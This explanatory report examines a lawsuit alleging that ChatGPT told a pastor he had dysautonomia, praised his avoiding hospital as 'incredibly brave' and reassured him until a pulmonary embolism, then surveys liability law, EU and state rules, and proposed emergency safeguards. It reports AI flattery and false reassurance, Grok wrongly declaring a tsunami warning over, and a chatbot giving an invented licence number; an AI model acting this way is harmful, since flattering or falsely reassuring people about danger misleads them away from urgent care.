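ChatGPT had told Winters that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control automatic functions including heart rate and blood pressure, and that he was right to rest in the recliner. Sitting still for weeks slows the blood in the legs, where clots can form and travel to the lungs. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". He told CBS News that when he asked about the emergency room, it replied that the staff would run routine tests and send him home (KYMA's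 *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026)).

Winters's lawyers selected the messages quoted here, and the full conversations might contain more warnings. OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. In the part of the statement that KYMA quotes, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes the messages.

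Winters called 911 himself once the danger was unmistakable. The alleged harm happened earlier, while he was still trying to find out whether he was in danger.

### The claims and the stage of the case

Winters makes eight claims. Four concern defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, while negligence requires proof of carelessness. The fifth rests on California's medical licensing laws and the sixth on its law against unfair business practices. In the seventh, Winters accuses Altman personally of taking over safety work before GPT-4o's release and rushing it. The last is for invasion of privacy, alleging that ChatGPT interfered with Winters's freedom of thought.

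Parts of the complaint appear to come from earlier cases about people who died. It includes a claim for "survival damages", which an estate seeks on behalf of a dead person, and at one point refers to a mental health crisis and delusional beliefs. The court can let lawyers correct such errors, but they make the complaint a less careful record than its detail suggests.

The complaint also relies on the Mount Sinai study and describes ChatGPT Health as built on GPT-4o's architecture. The version Mount Sinai tested ran on GPT-5 mini, so the study is poor evidence about the product Winters used.

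Winters's case has joined a group of lawsuits that San Francisco Superior Court is handling together, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026). The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is dated 3 February. The original group had 12 cases (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), which share questions of fact and law (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). Grouping them saves work before trial and implies nothing about who will win. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. No court appears to have ruled on Winters's own claims.

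OpenAI faces similar suits. The mother of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that ChatGPT gave him false information about drugs. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). David Rosenthal of Washington state alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses before he went into hospital with mental health problems (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, 2026). On 14 October, eight state attorneys general also announced suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the states' accusations resemble earlier claims against Meta about social media, so these suits may resolve little about emergencies.

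### Product or publication

The slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explain why it matters whether a chatbot is legally a product. Products are subject to a well-developed and demanding body of law. If a chatbot is instead a service or a form of expression, Winters probably loses his strict liability claims and has to prove negligence.

An American appeals court decided a close parallel, *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons*, in 1991. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The court rejected their claims against the publisher. It held that product liability covers physical objects and not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots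 use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product.

OpenAI can compare ChatGPT to the encyclopedia, and Winters can compare it to the chart. The chart seems the better comparison when someone asks which road is open during a fire. A long conversation about dizziness and faith looks more like expression. However, Putnam printed text that another person wrote, while OpenAI's own system generated the advice.

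In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide. She allowed product liability claims about the chatbot app's design to proceed, but not those about the ideas expressed in it. The George Mason University slides quote a journalist who called this AI's "Big Tobacco Moment", which is premature for a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, so her reasoning may never be tested at trial.

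Winters's lawyers have framed his case to fit this distinction, describing ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and the lack of an automatic cut-off as design defects. The same approach would suit a case about a flood. A false sentence about the river is arguably expression, so lawyers could instead challenge the design decision not to connect the chatbot to a free official feed.

### Duty and causation

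A negligence claim also requires a duty of care. California courts start from the rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others, then ask whether there are good reasons for an exception. They consider how foreseeable the harm was, how heavy a burden the duty would impose, and how it would affect the community. Foreseeability favours Winters, whose complaint cites OpenAI's figure of more than 230 million people a week seeking health advice. The burden is harder to judge, because a duty that made every provider refuse health questions would also deprive people of correct advice.

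American law generally does not require strangers to rescue each other, but a person who starts to help usually has to do so carefully. A chatbot that offers a recovery plan has arguably started to help, unlike a bystander who says nothing. It has also taken on much more responsibility than a chatbot that declines to answer and gives an emergency number.

Tech Justice Law's licensing claim relies on two California laws. One bars anyone from practising medicine without a licence, and the other, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars AI systems from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. The claim's obvious weakness is that the second law took effect more than five months after Winters's embolism. The complaint's examples also concern ChatGPT's authoritative tone and its use of his medical history, not any claim that it held a licence.

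Causation may be the hardest part. Winters's doctors concluded that immobility had led to the embolism, but said smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If clots caused the dizzy spells of 4 and 8 June, the weeks in the recliner cannot have caused those first clots. ChatGPT's mistake would then have been missing an existing illness, although advice to keep still could have made it worse. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, which better fits the explanation that clots caused the early dizziness.

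OpenAI can point out that an emergency crew also failed to recognise the problem on 8 June. Winters can reasonably reply that his wife is a registered nurse and that members of his church were urging him to see a doctor. With so many people pushing him towards care, ChatGPT's advice plausibly made the difference. His case would be much weaker if he had lived alone and already distrusted doctors.

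### How far a disclaimer protects a provider

ChatGPT carried a label telling users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Winters's lawyers call this inadequate. A general warning does little to correct a specific reassurance, especially one about the symptom that should prompt someone to check.

OpenAI goes further in its terms of use. It tells users not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and the 2025 terms limited its liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Winters bought a $20-a-month subscription in June 2025, so the limit in his case would be $100.

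California courts are unlikely to accept that limit for all his claims. Manufacturers there cannot use a contract to avoid strict liability for injuries, and state law forbids contracts that excuse fraud or deliberate harm. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's highest court also refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of liability for negligence, because patients needed the service and had no power to bargain. An app is less essential than a hospital, but the comparison is stronger if providers promote it for health questions.

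In October 2025 OpenAI published usage policies that bar people from using its services for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Tech Justice Law treats this rule as a fundamental change, but Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, said at the time that it was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. Less than three months later, the company launched ChatGPT Health and invited users to upload their medical records. That invitation is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes users responsible for avoiding personal medical advice.

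### Immunity for other people's words

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects internet companies from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides, which is why people generally cannot sue X over a user's false post. The law does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information.

A chatbot's answer lies somewhere between the two. When Grok told people that Hawaii's tsunami warning was over, it generated that sentence itself, whatever posts or old notices it had drawn on. xAI would find it hard to name another person who had provided it. The immunity argument is much stronger if a chatbot displays a county's incorrect evacuation notice word for word. Showing the exact text of an official alert is therefore probably the safest choice for both the provider and the user, but higher courts have not settled how Section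 230 applies to generated text.

### A family at dinner

Chatbots can also persuade people to seek care. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, Eric Hal Schwartz retells a Reddit post by someone whose father kept dropping his chopsticks at dinner. The father's right hand was numb, his mouth looked uneven and his speech was strange. He then seemed to improve, and the family nearly decided he was tired and should sleep it off.

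The writer described the symptoms to ChatGPT, which replied that they sounded like a stroke or something related and urged the family to get emergency help even though the symptoms were improving. This was the right advice because stroke symptoms that fade can come from a temporary blockage, and a larger stroke may follow within hours or days.

The story is an unverified post that spread because it had a happy ending, so it cannot show how often chatbots help. Lawsuits are selective too, since people whom a chatbot sent to hospital in time have no reason to sue. The two accounts are still useful to compare because in both, symptoms came and went and somebody was inclined to wait. In the post, ChatGPT argued against waiting, while the lawsuit alleges that it encouraged waiting.

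The father had several well-known signs of stroke, and the writer described them to ChatGPT all at once. Winters had vaguer symptoms, and ChatGPT had already given him a diagnosis during a conversation that had gone on for months. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to ArentFox Schiff. Most of the triage studies sent one message in a new conversation, and tests like that would miss this problem.

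### What companies say their chatbots will do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains the clearest promise about life-threatening emergencies. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict what it talks about, but when someone's life is at risk, Claude should still direct users to emergency services or give "basic safety information". A shop's chatbot running on Claude should therefore do this for a customer who reports a fire, even if the shop has told it to discuss only refunds. Claude should also tell people what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere.

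The constitution ranks safety above its other aims, but "safety" there means not undermining human oversight of AI, so the ranking does not require Claude to always give the most cautious medical advice.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The new version has five values, including harm minimisation, honesty and care, but its foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI considers users' instructions usually the best guide to their intent, within limits it sets. Emergencies test this approach because a frightened person may ask to be told that nothing is wrong. Winters says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain he did not need care. A model faithful to his deeper interests would have told him it could not be certain.

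Both documents describe intended behaviour. They do not guarantee it, and a user would have trouble enforcing either one in court.

OpenAI's emergency features are mainly for mental health crises. Besides the suicide-prevention banner, ChatGPT lets a user name someone it can contact if the user is in distress. Chatterjee (2026) warns in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person in crisis may have difficulty setting this up. The feature would be more useful if OpenAI offered it when users opened an account, before they needed it.

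Tech Justice Law argues that OpenAI could have intervened for Winters, because its software already scans messages for dangerous content and blocks requests for copyrighted song lyrics. That shows OpenAI can interrupt a conversation, but not that it can reliably recognize a medical emergency. Dizziness is harder to judge than lyrics, which software can compare with a known text, because it may be caused by a clot, dehydration or a bad night's sleep.

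No major provider appears to have promised to check official alerts before answering a question about a current hazard, to keep a basic service running in a disaster area, or to tell users promptly when live information is unavailable. Providers' published rules mainly cover what a chatbot should write, and include much less about whether it can get the facts or reply at all.

### When the power or network fails

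A chatbot depends on more equipment than most other emergency sources. The table assumes a typical phone with no special satellite service.

| Source | Charged phone | Working cell tower or Wi-Fi | Internet connection | Provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered radio | No | No | No | No |
| First-aid page saved on the phone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Official alert broadcast to phones | Yes | Yes, a tower | No | No |
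| Call to 911 | Yes | Yes | No, on an ordinary mobile call | No |
| General chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" entries apply only to the user's end of the connection, since dispatch centres' and broadcasters' own equipment can fail. In the United States, mobile networks must carry 911 calls even from a phone without a subscription, though that phone could not use a chatbot over the mobile network.

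Disasters often damage the equipment that chatbots need. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, the Federal Communications Commission reported that about 95 per cent of the island's cell sites were out of service. Technical faults far from any disaster can also make chatbots unavailable. On the morning of 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and X. All three relied on Cloudflare, so switching from one to another might not have helped.

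A chatbot that is reliable on ordinary days may make this risk worse, because people may stop keeping a first-aid booklet or memorising the evacuation route. They will notice that they need these only when the connection fails.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a duty on providers in disasters. Its strictest rules apply to search engines and online platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to public security, public health and people's physical well-being. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

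If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health across the EU or a significant part of it, the Commission can use Article 36 to require designated services to examine how they contribute to the threat and take measures against it. The measures can last up to three months and be extended once for the same length. Article 48 provides for voluntary protocols, under which services might display official crisis information prominently.

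A flood in one valley would probably not qualify as a crisis under Article 36. Even in a continental emergency, the Commission could act only after several steps, so the procedure suits a pandemic or war much better than a tsunami.

These rules already cover some AI answers because they are part of a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search and Grok's public answers on X. Standalone chatbots are harder to classify because the Act was not written with them in mind. It defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", which could include a written answer. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But size alone does not trigger the strictest duties, and at the start of 2026 the Commission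 was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT.

The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their intended use. It classes software for triaging emergency patients or prioritising emergency calls as high-risk, so such software must meet requirements for testing, accuracy and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2027. Even then, a general chatbot probably won't have to meet them if its provider does not intend it for triage. OpenAI describes its health product as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The law therefore gives providers a reason to disclaim triage even when millions of people use their chatbots for it.

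Providers of the most capable general models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. These include malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health. A false all-clear that kept someone in a flooded house might qualify, but the provider could report it only after learning about it.

Europe has gone further than the United States in treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also makes technically complex cases easier for claimants to prove. However, its preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a case like Winters's in Europe could still depend on whether the fault lay in the software or in the text it produced.

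### American state rules

California and New York require operators of certain chatbots to have crisis protocols, but only for a narrow set of emergencies. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California has had a similar requirement for companion chatbots since January 2026, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

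Neither law requires a protocol for chest pain, smoke or a tornado. It is also debatable which products count as companions under these laws. ChatGPT can provide company, but someone who uses it only for recipes and weather would be unlikely to call it a companion.

Other states are extending their licensing rules to chatbots. ArentFox Schiff mentions new laws in Delaware and Tennessee. It also mentions a lawsuit in which Pennsylvania accuses Character.AI of letting chatbots pose as licensed medical professionals, including one that gave an invented licence number. A ban on posing as a doctor is easy to defend because it removes a false reason to trust a chatbot while still letting it explain the signs of a stroke.

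### Emergency numbers first

The simplest proposed duty is to put the right emergency number at the top of any answer about a possible danger to life. The software around the model should choose the number based on the phone's location, since in earlier tests some answers gave British users American or Australian numbers.

Over-warning is the main cost. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the roughly 40 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each day has an emergency, and that an automatic trigger catches 95 per cent of emergencies but also fires in 5 per cent of other cases. These rates are assumptions. The daily totals would be

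40,000 × 0.95 = 38,000 correct warnings

39,960,000 × 0.05 = 1,998,000 unnecessary ones.

Only about one warning in 54 would concern a real emergency. If even a tenth of the people who received unnecessary warnings called an ambulance, dispatchers worldwide would receive about 200,000 extra calls a day. The chatbot should therefore reserve a direct instruction to call for clear danger signs. In less certain cases, it could list new symptoms that would make a call necessary. A 15-word line takes about five seconds to read, which is a minor delay for most users.

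Winters asks the court for stricter measures. ChatGPT would have to end the conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and refuse all questions about diagnosis and treatment. The first measure would cut off a bystander who had already called an ambulance and needed to know how to do chest compressions. The second would have prevented ChatGPT from telling the family at dinner that the father's symptoms sounded like a stroke.

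A narrower rule would forbid a chatbot to rule out an emergency from a description alone but let it point out danger signs. This would have barred the answer Winters got, "not something dangerous", and still allowed the warning about the stroke. It would also send some healthy people to hospital, and those without insurance would pay for the visit.

### Official alerts before generated advice

A second duty would be to show official alerts when users ask about current hazards. Before the model writes anything, the provider's software would look up alerts for the user's location and display their exact text above the answer. The main drawbacks are the engineering work and the loss of privacy from giving the provider a fairly precise location.

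The provider would also have to decide which questions trigger the check. If it looks only for words such as "flood", it will miss someone who asks for the quickest way to their mother's house across the river. Checking every message would catch that question but would mean tracking people who only want help with homework. The provider could instead let users switch on alerts for a chosen area, but people who never change their settings would not receive them.

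The chatbot's copy of an emergency alert would repeat any mistake in the original, as it would have with Hawaii's false missile alert. The screen should therefore make clear that the copy and the alert on the user's phone came from the same agency.

### Dates on answers and refusals without data

CAL FIRE's chatbot once gave a containment figure from a six-day-old update. Such mistakes would be easier to notice if providers had to show both when the software checked the page and when the agency published the information. The first time alone can mislead, because "Checked at 3.40 pm" sounds current even if the page was last updated on Tuesday. Showing both times takes almost no effort, although a hurried reader may skip them.

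If the software cannot reach an official source, the provider could have the chatbot decline to say whether the danger is real. Fadurudeen tried instructing a model to disclose what it could not see, and this failed, which suggests that the software should enforce the rule. The software should also stop the model from raising an alarm when it lacks official information, because the versions without alerts often raised false alarms.

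The value of declining depends on what the person can do next. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer, *h* the harm of a wrong one, and *a* the benefit the person would get from another source after a refusal. Answering is better only if

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* > *a*.

Suppose the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good. If *b* is the benefit of a right answer, the expected net benefit of answering is 0.9*b* − 0.5*b* = 0.4*b*. Someone who can easily open the weather service's page probably gains more from a refusal with a link, but someone with no working source except the chatbot gains nothing from a refusal and is better off with the answer. If a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good, even someone with no other source is better off without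 an answer.

A chatbot can seldom identify which of these people is asking, but it can separate questions about current conditions from general advice. If it cannot check whether an evacuation order is in force, it can say so, then explain what to take, how to recognise danger and why nobody should drive through floodwater. People who speak little English or cannot afford a doctor still get most of the help, and the chatbot leaves out only what it cannot support.

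### Independent tests

ArentFox Schiff advises AI developers to commission outside audits of consumer health tools and to make sure emergency referrals appear reliably. Winters wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe.

Tests need far more emergencies than most studies have used. If a chatbot misses none of *n* separate emergencies, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 100 therefore takes about 300 different emergencies with no misses. A perfect score on the 28 emergencies that each chatbot faced in the psychiatric study would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as about 10 per cent.

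Auditors should count false alarms as well as misses, and include long conversations like Winters's. A full audit takes time, and providers now replace models every few months, so auditing every release in advance would delay improvements as well as new faults. Testing the live product continuously and publishing the results would be quicker, and a rise in the miss rate could trigger a suspension.

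Auditors and courts also need access to old versions of models. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so outsiders cannot rerun Winters's conversations on the product he used. He has asked the court to have GPT-4o destroyed, but destroying it too early would eliminate some of the best evidence for his case.

### Something that works offline

Providers could store a set of emergency instructions on the phone when someone installs the app. The instructions might cover CPR, severe bleeding, choking, stroke, burns and floods, with pictures and in the user's own language. Experts could check every word in advance, and the pages would take up very little space.

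Compared with fixed pages, a small language model on the phone could answer more varied questions but would use more storage and battery power. It would also make more mistakes than a large model. A fixed page is the better choice for chest compression instructions. Neither would reflect changes made to an evacuation order after the phone lost its connection, so the app should label the material as general advice and show when it last received an alert.

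Providers would have to keep updating the stored pages, since first-aid guidelines change, and a phone that has been offline for a year may hold old advice. Some users would mistake the stored pages for live guidance. But an app that shows only an error message would be much worse, and people whose network has failed are the least able to find another source.
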